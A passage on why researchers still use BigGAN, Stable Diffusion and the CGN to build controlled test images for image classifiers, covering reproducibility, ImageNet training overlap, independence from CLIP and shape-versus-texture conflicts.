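Access to the generator's internals is a reason to use BigGAN or Stable Diffusion rather than a commercial image editor. With BigGAN, an experimenter can store every activation, copy some of them, and restore the original picture exactly. Stable Diffusion's weights are also public, and its output is repeatable if the sampling adds no randomness. A company that sells an editor may not give access to the model's activations or random input, and it can replace the model between two experiments.

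BigGAN was also trained only on ImageNet, like many of the classifiers under test. If an edit fails to separate koalas from trees, an experimenter can check how often the two appear together in the training photographs. This check is much harder for a diffusion model trained on a vast collection of web images.

Another reason to keep using BigGAN is that it was built without CLIP, so its images can serve as a separate check on how CLIP compares with other classifiers. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, Prabhu and colleagues filter their edits with CLIP, and three of the four reference models that Zhang and colleagues used were versions of CLIP. Both groups then tested CLIP models on the resulting images.

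The CGN is still useful for testing conflicts between shape and texture because, unlike the three newer test sets, it combines the shape of one ImageNet class with the texture of another. An ostrich with strawberry skin has a label for each cue, so the classifier's answer can show which one it followed. A knitted backpack also has an unusual surface, but "knitted" is not an ImageNet class, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the classifier followed the texture. A current image editor could probably make an ostrich with strawberry skin, but the experimenter would then have to check that the bird's outline hadn't changed.
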